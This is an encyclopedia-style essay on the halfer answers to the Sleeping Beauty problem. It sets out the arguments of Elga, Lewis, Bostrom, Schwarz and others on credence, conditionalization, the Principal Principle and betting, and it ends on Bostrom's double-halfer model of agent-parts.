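# The halfer position on the Sleeping Beauty problem, from David Lewis to the double halfers

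## The experiment, Elga's argument for one third and Lewis's for one half

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about rational belief. Researchers wake a woman once or twice, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and a drug erases her memory of any earlier waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads? Most of the debate is between two answers, one third and one half. Those who answer one half are called halfers, and they disagree about how confident she should be in heads after someone tells her that it is Monday. The American philosopher David Lewis held that her confidence should rise to two thirds, while the double halfers hold that it should stay at one half.

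The dispute is over a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 1/2 in heads is as confident of heads as of tails.

### The experiment

Examples of this kind go back to unpublished work by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein analysed one in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker named the problem. Philosophers began to debate it widely after Adam Elga argued for one third in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Lewis answered him in 2001 with a short paper, *Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Elga*.

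In Lewis's telling, the researchers explain the plan to Beauty on Sunday, make sure that she believes it, and put her to sleep. On Monday they wake her briefly, at first without telling her what day it is, and later tell her that it is Monday. Then they erase her memory of the waking and she goes back to sleep. If the coin lands heads, she sleeps until Wednesday, when the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they also wake her briefly on Tuesday. When she first wakes, her evidence is the same on Monday and Tuesday. She can tell the Wednesday waking apart from the others, so it plays no part in the puzzle. Lewis also makes her a "paragon of probabilistic rationality", so whatever credence she has is the one she ought to have.

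In Elga's version, nobody tells Beauty what day it is. Elga asks what she would believe if she were to learn it. In Lewis's version, someone announces the day to her, so we can ask for her credence in heads on Sunday, on waking, and after the announcement.

When Beauty wakes, and before anyone tells her the day, she knows that she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
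- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

H1 belongs to a different possible world from T1 and T2, because the coin lands differently. A complete history of the tails world contains both wakings, and someone who knew all of it could still wonder which one was happening now. Philosophers represent this kind of uncertainty with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked in them. T1 and T2 are the same possible world with different days marked.

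An older example makes the same point without a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of that library. His reading gives him uncentred evidence, which is evidence about what the world is like, but he may still lack the centred evidence he needs about who and where he is.

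### What Elga and Lewis agree on

Elga and Lewis share nearly all their premises. Both hold that on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, since she knows that the coin is fair and has no other evidence about how it lands.

They also agree that on waking she should give T1 and T2 equal credence. Elga defends this with a very weak principle of indifference. T1 and T2 feel the same to Beauty, and because they belong to the same possible world, the same uncentred propositions are true in both. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so she should not favour either now. This reasoning does not extend to H1 and T1, which differ in how the coin lands, and nobody in this debate reaches one third simply by counting three situations and dividing.

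Neither Elga nor Lewis thinks that waking gives Beauty new uncentred evidence. She already knew that she would wake at least once, however the coin landed. Elga adds that she might even have known on Sunday exactly what waking would feel like. Waking therefore rules out no possible world.

Finally, both use conditionalization to handle the announcement. Under this rule, when Beauty learns evidence E, her new credence in a claim A equals her old credence in A given E. This is P(A and E) divided by P(E), where P stands for her credences before she learns E. "It is Monday" rules out T2, so her credences in H1 and T1 increase by the same factor so that they add up to 1.

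These shared premises leave a single number open. Write h for her credence in heads on waking. H1 then has credence h, while T1 and T2 have (1 − h)/2 each. After the announcement her credence in heads is

h / (h + (1 − h)/2) = 2h / (1 + h).

For every h strictly between 0 and 1, this is larger than h. Learning that it is Monday must make Beauty more confident of heads, because it removes a possibility in which the coin lands tails. Elga starts with the credence after the announcement and derives h from it, while Lewis starts with h and derives the later credence. The formula also means that nobody who accepts all the shared premises can give heads 1/2 both before and after the announcement, so the double halfers need a different theory.

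### Elga's argument, from Monday back to waking

The researchers wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. They could toss the coin before or after Monday's waking, and Elga holds that her credence on waking should be the same either way. He therefore supposes that they toss it afterwards and that Beauty knows this.

Suppose she now learns that it is Monday. The coin is fair and has not been tossed yet. Elga's central premise is that her credence in heads should be 1/2, as it would be for any fair coin before a toss. He calls it irrelevant that she will be woken again if and only if the coin lands tails.

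If heads has credence 1/2 once T2 is ruled out, then H1 and T1 must have had equal credence before the announcement. T1 and T2 also had equal credence. The three credences add up to 1, so each is 1/3. H1 is the only situation in which Beauty is awake and the coin lands heads, so her credence in heads on waking is 1/3. The formula gives the same result, since 2h/(1 + h) = 1/2 only if h = 1/3. Elga also mentions a more familiar argument, that in a long series of experiments about a third of all wakings would be heads-wakings, but his own derivation does not rely on it.

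His conclusion has an odd consequence, which he accepts. Beauty falls asleep with credence 1/2 in heads and wakes with 1/3, yet she has learned nothing new about what the world is like. Nor can anyone blame the drug, since on Monday she has not yet taken it. Elga's explanation is that her own position in time has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday, finding out that it was 1:01 rather than 1:02 would have told her nothing about heads. When she wakes on Monday, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 1/2, and given that it is Tuesday it is 0. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by her credence in each day:

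(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

Elga also concedes that his answer conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under even a heavily qualified form of the principle, someone should have today the credence she is certain she will have tomorrow, if she is also certain that she will neither get new information nor suffer a mental mishap before then. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, but she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday. Elga treats the case as a counterexample to the principle. A reader who is surer of Reflection than of Elga's premise about Monday can reject the premise instead.

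### Lewis's argument, from Sunday forward to Monday

Lewis starts from the premise that only new relevant evidence, centred or uncentred, can change a credence. What Beauty learns on waking is that she is now in H1, T1 or T2. Lewis grants that this is new centred evidence, since on Sunday she was in none of them. He denies that it bears on whether the coin lands heads or tails. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a recent defence of the halfer position, the same thought takes the form of Bayes' theorem. Beauty is sure to wake whatever the coin does, so the probability of waking is 1 and so is its probability given heads:

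P(heads | waking) = P(waking | heads) × P(heads) / P(waking) = (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

Thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 on waking and 1/2 after the announcement. They reply to Lewis that "I am awake now" carries more information than "I wake at some point". Lewis has to reject this claim for his argument to work.

If the premise holds, the other credences follow. Heads keeps its Sunday credence of 1/2, so H1 has credence 1/2. The remaining half belongs to tails and divides equally, which gives T1 and T2 1/4 each. Beauty is then three-quarters confident that it is Monday, where Elga's Beauty is only two-thirds confident. When she hears that it is Monday, T2 drops out, and conditionalization gives

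(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already derived both distributions in 1997, from two rules for what a forgetful decision maker should believe about where she is in a sequence of events. One rule matches belief to the long-run share of visits to each point and assigns 1/3 to each of the three. The other divides the probability of each whole course of events equally among the points at which the person has to act, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They adopted the first rule for their own analysis, called the second reasonable as well, and said they had no firm view about which was right.

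They did find a practical danger in the second. Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin lands heads and costs her $1 if it lands tails. With credence 1/2 in heads, the bet looks favourable and she accepts. But if the coin lands tails she accepts it twice, so her plan gives her an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. The plan is bad, but her credence may not be the reason. She could keep 1/2 and decline the bet because tails would make her pay twice. Whether a halfer is entitled to reason that way depends on the theory of rational choice, and can't be settled by the bet alone.

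### The Principal Principle and the news that it is Monday

Most readers find Lewis's first step natural and his last one hard to accept. In the last step, Beauty knows that it is Monday, that the coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet, but she is twice as confident of heads as of tails. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, calls this "a bitter pill to swallow". It is especially awkward for Lewis because he proposed a well-known rule tying credence to chance.

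He had stated the rule in 1980, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, and called it the Principal Principle: credence should match the known objective chance unless one has inadmissible evidence. Chance here means the objective probability of a single event, such as one particular toss, whatever anyone believes about it. In Lewis's notation, let C be any reasonable initial credence function, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. Then

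C(A | X and E) = x.

The proviso about admissible evidence matters most for Beauty, and Lewis explained it with a coin due to be tossed at noon. If you are sure that its chance of heads is 50 percent, your credence in heads should be 1/2. It should stay at 1/2 even if you also know that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided you remain sure that the chance this time is 50 percent. Past tosses bear on this one only through its chance, and you are already sure of that. But if a fairly reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, your credence should be close to 1, although the chance just before noon was 50 percent. The witness's report is inadmissible because it is evidence about the outcome that does not come through the chance.

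Lewis did not define admissibility. He proposed that information about the past and present is admissible "as a rule", and he added that qualification because of strange cases, such as seers who foresee the outcomes of chance events and time travellers who have watched future tosses.

His reply to Elga relies on the same kind of exception. Lewis accepts that the chance of heads is 1/2 and that Beauty knows it, but he denies that the Principal Principle tells her to match her credence to it, because "it is Monday" is inadmissible evidence. He compares her case to that of a prophet whose record is so good that we have to take seriously the idea that he gets news from the future. The prophet seldom says outright what will happen, but he advises people on what credences to have, and his advice sometimes departs from the known chances. Lewis says that if the prophet's record is good enough, we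 should follow his advice and disregard the chances. Beauty has no prophet and receives no signal from Tuesday, but when she hears that it is Monday, she still learns something about the future, namely that she is not in it. Until then, she had to allow that it might already be Tuesday and that the coin had landed tails. Ruling this out gives her evidence about the toss without changing what she believes about the coin's chance on Monday.

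One objection to Lewis is that "It is Monday" looks like ordinary information about the present, which he had classed as admissible. He could reply that his rule of thumb about the past and present covered only uncentred propositions, since in 1980 he set centred worlds aside as a complication. He can also point out that the announcement changes Beauty's credence on Elga's account too. Both accounts raise her credence in heads by one sixth, from 1/3 to 1/2 for Elga and from 1/2 to 2/3 for Lewis. Elga's Beauty departs from the coin's original chance when she wakes and returns to it when she learns the day, whereas Lewis's Beauty departs from it only when she learns the day.

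The thirder can easily excuse the earlier departure. On waking, Beauty does not know whether the toss is still to come, and by Lewis's own account a past event has no chance of turning out differently. If it is Tuesday, the present chance of heads is 0. Lewis needs the analogy with the prophet to excuse the later departure, but a thirder can agree that news from the future would override the chances and still deny that Beauty has received any. Although the analogy explains how 2/3 could be compatible with the Principal Principle, the reason for 2/3 is still the premise that Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking.

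According to another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, in *Credence and self-location*, all sides agree that they must give up some principle they value. Thirders give up conditionalization and Reflection, and halfers give up the Principal Principle. David Lewis would not have agreed that he was giving up the Principal Principle, since he thought its proviso covered the case. Peter Lewis tries to keep all three principles by giving heads a credence of 1/2 and "heads and it is Monday" a credence of 1/3. The drawback is that Beauty, while awake, gives different credences to two claims that she knows are either both true or both false.

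### Three positions and their support

The double halfers agree with Lewis about waking and with Elga about Monday, and they change the rule for how Beauty updates her credence when she learns what day it is. Her credence in heads at the three moments is then as follows.

| Moment | Double halfer | Lewisian halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
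| Told that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Most published positions are thirder, according to Ackermans, and many philosophers regard the Lewisian view as coherent but implausible. Thirders have a smaller lead in the profession at large. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for its 2020 survey of academic philosophers give 27.74 percent for one third, 18.65 percent for one half and 53.61 percent for "other", which includes the undecided, so thirders outnumbered halfers by about three to two. These shares come from 429 respondents; another 702 skipped the question or said that they did not know the issue well enough. PhilPapers asked only about Beauty's credence on waking, so its figure for one half includes both Lewisian and double halfers.

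## Whether waking up is evidence about the coin

Every halfer needs the premise that waking leaves Beauty's credence in heads where it was on Sunday. Lewis said little in its defence. Nick Bostrom, who defends a double-halfer model, objected in *Sleeping Beauty and Self-Location* (2007) that the premise fits badly with Lewis's claim that learning "It is Monday" raises her credence in heads to 2/3. Bostrom argued that "It is Monday" and "I am in the experiment now" are both purely centred, and that Lewis gives no reason why only the first should change her credence.

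### Ruling out heads and Tuesday

Thirders think that waking up is evidence against heads. Besides H1, T1 and T2, there is a fourth combination of coin and day, heads and Tuesday (H2). Beauty sleeps through H2, so when she wakes she can rule it out. If she gave each of the four combinations credence 1/4 beforehand, the remaining three now get 1/3 each. Only one of them is a heads case, so her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

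Thirders have to explain where Beauty's prior credence of 1/4 in H2 comes from. On Sunday she is sure that it is Sunday. By the time it could be Tuesday, she is either awake and has already excluded H2, or asleep and apparently without any credences.

In *Sleeping Beauty: In Defence of Elga* (2002), Cian Dorr answered by changing the story so that the researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. If it lands tails, they give her the usual amnesia drug after Monday's waking. If it lands heads, they give her a weaker drug that only delays her memories of Monday. When she wakes on Tuesday after heads, she can't tell for the first minute which waking it is, and then she remembers Monday.

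During that first minute Beauty should give each of the four combinations 1/4. If the minute passes and no memories return, she can exclude H2, and conditionalization gives heads 1/3. Dorr held that she is then in the same position as the original Beauty, except that she had to wait a minute, and he saw no reason why that should matter.

Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, accepts this reasoning about the variant but denies that it applies to the original problem. In the variant, Beauty might have learned that the coin had landed heads, because a flood of memories would have raised her credence in heads to 1. The absence of those memories therefore has to lower her credence. In the original problem, nothing that could happen to Beauty on waking would tell her that it was Tuesday and the coin had landed heads, so Bradley concludes that she can't update on not learning this.

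As a general rule, though, it is too strict to require that you could have learned the opposite. Ackermans imagines that you don't know which day of June it is and give all thirty days equal credence. Someone tosses a coin and hides the result. If it lands heads and the date is anything but June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds later, you are still alive. You could never have learned that you were dead, but you should clearly now be almost certain of tails. Conditionalizing on your survival lowers your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/31.

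Dorr later explained, in a note to *A challenge for halfers*, why he had altered the story. He thinks 1/3 is exactly right only if the expected amount of conscious, rational life in the universe does not depend on the coin. In ordinary cases, one extra waking makes a negligible difference to that amount. But if Beauty were the only rational being in the universe, and tails doubled her conscious life, Dorr would give heads 1/2.

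Unlike the traveller in June, the original Beauty seems to have had no earlier moment at which she gave the excluded possibility any credence. Terence Horgan tried to do without such a moment. He assigned 1/4 to each of the four combinations, based on a part of Beauty's present information that leaves out the fact that she is awake, and then added that fact. Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, objected that this neglects how epistemic probability works. Pust argued that Beauty would be unconscious in H2 and so could never have evidence while H2 was true. Its prior probability for her is therefore 0, so waking cannot lower it. Horgan replied that the 1/4 measures how far a body of information supports H2, whether or not anyone could have that information in H2. Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, offered a new version of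 the argument that they consider immune to Pust's objections, and Pust replied to them.

Dorr has another argument that doesn't need H2. Give Beauty's room a skylight, and let the weather on each day be in one of n equally likely states, independent of the coin and of the other day's weather. When she wakes and sees weather m, she learns an uncentred proposition that she did not know on Sunday, namely that she wakes at least once during weather m. Tails makes this likelier, because it gives her two chances. If she conditionalizes her Sunday credences on it, her credence in heads is

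(1/2 × 1/n) / (1/2 × 1/n + 1/2 × (1 − ((n − 1)/n)²)) = n / (3n − 1).

This equals 1/2 when n is 1, 2/5 when n is 2, and about 0.345 when n is 10. Real wakings differ in many small ways, such as the noise of traffic or how hungry she is, so a halfer who updates like this will have a credence very close to 1/3 in any realistic version of the experiment. Dorr finds it absurd that the weather should matter. In his example, she wakes with her eyes shut, and her credence in heads is 1/2 even though she knows that whatever she sees when she opens them will justify a lower one.

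A Lewisian halfer can avoid this by conditionalizing on "the weather is in state m now", which is equally likely in H1, T1 and T2 and so leaves heads at 1/2. But the uncentred part of what Beauty learns still favours tails. If her credence stays at 1/2, the centred part must favour heads just enough to cancel that effect, and Lewis can no longer say that the centred part of her new evidence has no bearing on the coin.

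### Beauty's dreams

Pust's objection assumes that Beauty has no credences while she is asleep. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, remarks that she could be dreaming rather than unconscious. Ackermans uses that possibility to argue against Lewis.

Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream every night, in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason as well as she does awake. She dreams early on Monday and early on Tuesday, however the coin lands. In Lewis's version, the researchers erase her memories of Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so in both dreams the last thing she remembers is Sunday evening, and she can't tell which morning it is.

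Ackermans first argues that Beauty's credence in heads while she dreams should be 1/2. The dreaming Beauty's evidence differs from the waking Beauty's only in that nobody has woken her yet today. Lewis holds that being woken is irrelevant to the coin and that Beauty should give heads 1/2 once she is awake. He should therefore accept that she should also give heads 1/2 beforehand. The dream is not evidence about the coin, because she has it however the coin lands.

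In the dream, heads covers both H1 and H2, and she can't yet exclude H2. H2 therefore takes some of the 1/2, and her credence in H1 is less than 1/2. Call it x. Then the researchers wake her and she learns that H2 is false. Conditionalization gives

P(heads) = x / (x + 1/2),

which is below 1/2 whenever x is. If x is 0.4, for example, heads drops to 4/9. A Lewisian halfer can hardly object to conditionalizing here, because excluding H2 is the same kind of step as excluding T2 when Beauty hears that it is Monday.

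Ackermans gets from "less than 1/2" to exactly 1/3 by adding two assumptions about the dream. The first is that Monday and Tuesday feel the same, so by Elga's principle of indifference, Beauty's credence in each outcome of the coin is split equally between the two days. The second is that the day and the coin are independent before anyone wakes her. Each of the four combinations of day and outcome then has credence 1/4, so x is 1/4 and the formula gives 1/3.

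A halfer could avoid the problem by holding that the dreamer should be certain it is Monday. But then Beauty would learn nothing from the announcement "it is Monday", and Lewis could not derive 2/3. Double halfers have more options because they already reject ordinary conditionalization on centred evidence. They can shift all of H2's credence to H1 when Beauty wakes, but Ackermans points out that the same shift in the June case would leave the survivor with credence 1/2 in "heads and June 1".

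The remaining reply is that the original Beauty has no dreams, or none in which the norms of rationality apply to her. Ackermans answers with evidentialism, the view that what a person may believe depends only on her evidence. A dream that Beauty would have had whether the coin landed heads or tails is no evidence about the coin. A Beauty who remembers such a dream therefore has the same relevant evidence as one who doesn't, and they should have the same credence. Someone who rejects evidentialism can still treat them differently, but has to explain why it matters how each came to have that evidence. A dreamless Beauty can also work out what credences she would have had if she had dreamed. If those credences are better, it is hard to see why she should not adopt them.

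I think the argument does settle one thing, which is that "she was just woken" can't be irrelevant in every version of the story.

 Whether it is relevant when she sleeps without dreaming depends on evidentialism, and the best recent defence of Lewis starts by rejecting that view.

### Choosing an update on Sunday

Schwarz accepts most of what thirders say about Beauty's evidence. The plan of the experiment supports the four combinations of coin and day equally, and being awake rules out heads and Tuesday, so her evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. But Schwarz denies that she should therefore believe heads to that degree. On this view, a rational person carries earlier beliefs forward and revises them, and the drug may prevent Beauty from doing so. She should therefore choose, on Sunday, the update she expects to leave her with the most accurate beliefs.

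An accuracy score measures how close a set of credences comes to the truth. Schwarz requires the score to be strictly proper, which means that anyone who uses it expects her own credences to score better than any others. Beauty's choice on Sunday fixes her credences on Monday and, if the coin lands tails, again on Tuesday, when the drug resets her mind, so she has to decide how to count those two occasions.

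A common penalty for inaccuracy, the Brier score, shows what depends on this. If Beauty wakes with credence x in heads, her penalty is (1 − x)² if the coin lands heads and x² if it lands tails. If she averages over the two tails-wakings, her expected penalty is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2. If she totals them, the second term doubles and the lowest point moves to x = 1/3. Averaging over all three situations gives H1 a weight of 1/2 and T1 and T2 a weight of 1/4 each, which are Lewis's credences. When Beauty then learns that it is Monday, the most accurate update is to 2/3. Schwarz checks whether she would prefer, on Sunday, to arrange for a credence of 1/2 after that news. By the averaging rule she would not, because Monday has only half weight if the coin lands tails.

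Schwarz defends averaging with the case of Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday. While he sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and rebuilds it on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it also builds a second copy on another moon, Tuesday. If accuracy is totalled rather than averaged, Fred should wake with credence 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, someone undecided about a version of quantum mechanics in which people constantly split should grow more confident of it just by waiting, which Schwarz finds plainly wrong.

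The verdict applies less clearly to Beauty. Schwarz notes that Fred does not exist on the second moon if the coin lands heads, so his evidence arguably supports heads to degree 1/2 anyway. A thirder can agree about Fred and still say that Beauty, who exists on Tuesday even if the coin lands heads, should wake with credence 1/3 in heads.

The approach gives a principled answer to Dorr's case of the two drugs. Beauty's updated beliefs occur twice in that case however the coin lands, so averaging gives 1/3 once the memories fail to return, whereas it gives 1/2 in the original experiment. The approach has more difficulty with Wednesday, when the experiment is over. Schwarz's *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* takes up a question from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about what Beauty should believe then. The natural answer is 1/2, but the comparison with Fred suggests 2/3, because a Monday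 self in the tails world seems to have no successor. Schwarz thinks the comparison fails here and favours 1/2, but has no derivation that works on every theory of choice.

Ackermans finds a more damaging problem in which memories the drug erases. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version they erase it either way, and in Elga's they erase her memory of every waking. If Beauty wakes on Wednesday with no memory since Sunday, the update she chose on Sunday applies to that waking too, so the waking must be included in the average.

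| Version | When researchers erase her memory | Wakings in the average if heads | Wakings in the average if tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, only if tails | Monday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, either way | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | 3/7 |

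So the rule makes Beauty a thirder in the version Lewis described. These differences hardly seem to matter, since Beauty can always tell Wednesday apart from the other days. Ackermans gives a more extreme case in which, if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on a million days, loses her memory each time, and learns the date at once on every day except Monday and Tuesday. The extra days reduce the weight of T1 and T2 so much that she should wake on Monday with a credence of about 0.999998 in heads.

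Ackermans also proposes repairing the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three versions and in the million-day case, and 2/3 after the announcement. It also provides a reply to the dream argument, because it gives 1/3 for a Beauty who dreams and 1/2 for one who doesn't. Ackermans calls this the most plausible defence of Lewisian halfing.

A remaining problem is how far ahead Beauty should look. On Sunday she knows that she will later hear that it is Monday and will conditionalize on it. If accuracy is what matters, she should care about her beliefs both before and after the announcement. Ackermans gives the two stages equal weight and, using the Brier score, calculates that her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42, which is neither the halfer's 1/2 nor the thirder's 1/3. Schwarz could consider only the first update, and does say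 that the averaging rule is only for immediate successors. But Schwarz also leans towards judging an update by everything that follows from it, and has no general rule for doing so.

### Frequencies and bets

The simplest argument for one third also depends on the choice between averaging and totalling. If the experiment is run a thousand times, about 500 tosses land heads and produce 500 wakings, while the other 500 land tails and produce 1,000. About a third of all wakings therefore follow heads, and a Beauty who always guessed tails would be right at about two wakings out of three.

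Halfers accept that, over a long series of trials, about a third of Beauty's wakings follow heads. They point out that her question is about a toss, and half the tosses land heads. The frequency of heads-wakings should guide her only if she ought to treat this waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the series, and halfers deny that she should. This is the same disagreement as the one about accuracy. As Schwarz notes, Kierland and Monton observed in 2005 that thirding does best on expected total accuracy and halfing on expected average accuracy.

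Bets seem to offer a way to settle the dispute, because a wrong credence can lose money. In *Beauty and the Bets* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers, a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together lose money whatever happens. On Sunday Beauty bets $15 on tails at even odds, and at every waking she bets $10 on heads at even odds. If her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout, she regards each bet as fair.

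| | Sunday's bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$15 | +$10 | −$5 |
| Tails | +$15 | −$10 twice | −$5 |

She loses $5 either way. A thirder would turn down the waking bets, since she thinks each is twice as likely to lose as to win.

The halfer can reply, as she did to Piccione and Rubinstein's bet, that the number of bets depends on the coin. Suppose a bookmaker announces that he will count your bet on heads twice if the coin lands tails. You would refuse even odds without doubting that the coin was fair. Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued similarly in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006). If they are right, Hitchcock's bets show that Beauty should bet as though heads had probability 1/3, but don't settle what she should believe.

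Frank Arntzenius pointed out in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (2002) that whether a halfer should refuse the bets depends on whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory. Suppose that at each waking she is offered a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her present choice causes. Accepting now doesn't affect what she does at the other waking, so the bet's expected value is 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $10 = 0, and any small bonus will make her accept. Under evidential decision theory, she also considers what her choice is evidence of. If she accepts now, she almost certainly accepts at the other waking too, so tails would cost her $20. The expected value is then 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5, and she declines.

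Schwarz's blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played against one's own clone. Each player does better by opening their box, whatever the other does. But if both open their boxes, each can expect to lose $10, and if neither does, they lose nothing. Causal decision theory favours opening the box, while evidential decision theory favours leaving it shut.

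Evidential reasoning causes trouble for a thirder instead, because she counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her choice. Suppose she is offered a bet at each waking that wins $5 on tails and loses $15 on heads. She takes accepting now as evidence that she accepts at every waking, so she expects to win $10 in total on tails. She therefore values accepting at 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $15, or about $1.67, and takes the bet. If she also took a fair $12 bet on heads on Sunday, she loses $3 overall if the coin lands heads and $2 if it lands tails. R. A. Briggs, in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), concluded that causal decision theorists should favour a credence of one third in heads and evidential decision theorists one half.

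Even this division may be too simple. Schwarz describes a Dutch book against causal thirders. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. At each waking she may say "deal". If the coin lands heads, saying it costs her $9. If it lands tails, she gains a total of $6 if she says it on both days, and nothing otherwise. A causal thirder who is at least three-quarters confident that, given tails, she says "deal" at the other waking will say it now, and she loses $1 however the coin lands. Schwarz is not surprised that halfers lose on Hitchcock's bets either, since the drug makes Beauty fall short of ideal rationality and a bookmaker can exploit that.

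Halfers cannot safely rely on evidential decision theory either. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs bets for a variant of the experiment that exploit evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires that Beauty's choice be evidence about what she would do both at wakings where her information is exactly the same and at wakings where it is different but symmetric. An evidential halfer who wants to resist the argument has to explain why her choice is evidence about the wakings with the same information but not about those with symmetric information.

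## How double halfers keep one half on learning that it is Monday

On Lewis's view, Beauty's credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. A halfer might accept this increase when tails adds only one waking. But its size depends on how many times she would be woken if the coin landed tails, and Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, worked out what happens when that number is very large.

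### A million wakings

In Bostrom's Extreme Sleeping Beauty, Beauty wakes a million more times after Monday if the coin lands tails, instead of once more as in the original problem. A thirder wakes with a credence of 1/1,000,002 in heads. A Lewisian halfer wakes with a credence of 1/2 in heads, but raises it to 1,000,001/1,000,002 when she learns that it is Monday. She is then practically certain that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads.

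In a related case, Beauty the High Roller, the researchers will toss a fair coin ten times. Only on Monday, they offer Beauty a bet. If all ten tosses land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. If any lands tails, she loses $100,000, and they wake her every day for a million days in all, erasing her memory each time. She knows these rules, so she can infer from the offer that it is Monday.

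The chance of ten heads is 1/1,024, and at that credence the bet has an expected value of about −$99,901. A Lewisian halfer does wake with a credence of 1/1,024 in ten heads. But if any toss lands tails, only one waking in a million is Monday's, so on learning the day she moves to

(1/1,024) / (1/1,024 + 1,023/1,024 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.999.

Beauty now expects to gain about $897. Bostrom gives 99.8 percent and $798 because he doubles the probability of Monday given tails in a footnote, but the bet still looks favorable. He imagines Lewis's ghost recommending the bet, and thinks Beauty would be crazy to follow the advice. She can't justify refusing by saying that she would bet more often if the coin landed tails, since she is offered the bet only once.

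Lewis's Beauty also loses money on a simpler pair of bets, which Kai Draper and Joel Pust published in 2008 and Hawley (2010) retells in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*. On Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, once she knows the day, she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 if it lands heads. Each price matches her credence at the time, but only one ticket pays out, so she spends $35 and gets back $30. The bookmaker sleeps, wakes and forgets along with her, so he knows nothing that she doesn't. If her credence in heads on Monday were 1/2, she would pay $15 for the second ticket and break even.

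In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, Meacham (2008) objects to Lewis without using bets. Suppose you give equal credence to an ordinary world and to one where scientists make n brains in vats, with experiences exactly like yours, and then destroy them. On Lewis's view, your credence in the second world stays at 1/2 when the scientists make the brains, but is divided among the n + 1 people you might be. After they destroy the brains, your credence in that world drops to 1/(n + 2). For n = 1, this is 1/3, the credence Lewis gives tails once Beauty learns that it is Monday. For a large n, Meacham says, you could watch an enemy make and destroy the brains and not believe what you saw.

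### Bostrom's agent-parts

Bostrom rejects the thirder's answer as well, because in the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment similar reasoning favours whichever theory implies more observers. He therefore wants Beauty's credence to be 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday, and has to explain why she doesn't reach 2/3 by conditionalizing.

Bostrom divides a person's life into short stretches, which he calls agent-parts. H1, T1 and T2 describe three agent-parts, none of whom knows what day it is. Like Lewis, he gives them credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so before the announcement Beauty's credence in heads given Monday is 2/3. But the Beauty who has heard the announcement is a different agent-part. She learns that she is one of two agent-parts who know that it is Monday, one in the heads world and one in the tails world. Before the announcement, her credence in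 this was 0, because she knew that nobody had told her the day. A credence conditional on something with credence 0 is undefined, so she can't find her new credence in heads by conditionalizing. Each world has a prior credence of 1/2 and contains one informed Beauty, so her credence in heads is 1/2.

Bostrom concludes that his model only seems to violate conditionalization. But whenever anyone learns anything, a better-informed agent-part replaces a less informed one, so the same argument could block every ordinary update. Bostrom replies that the change of agent-part is usually irrelevant, though he has no independent test for when it matters. He relies on the High Roller and Presumptuous Philosopher cases to show that it matters here.

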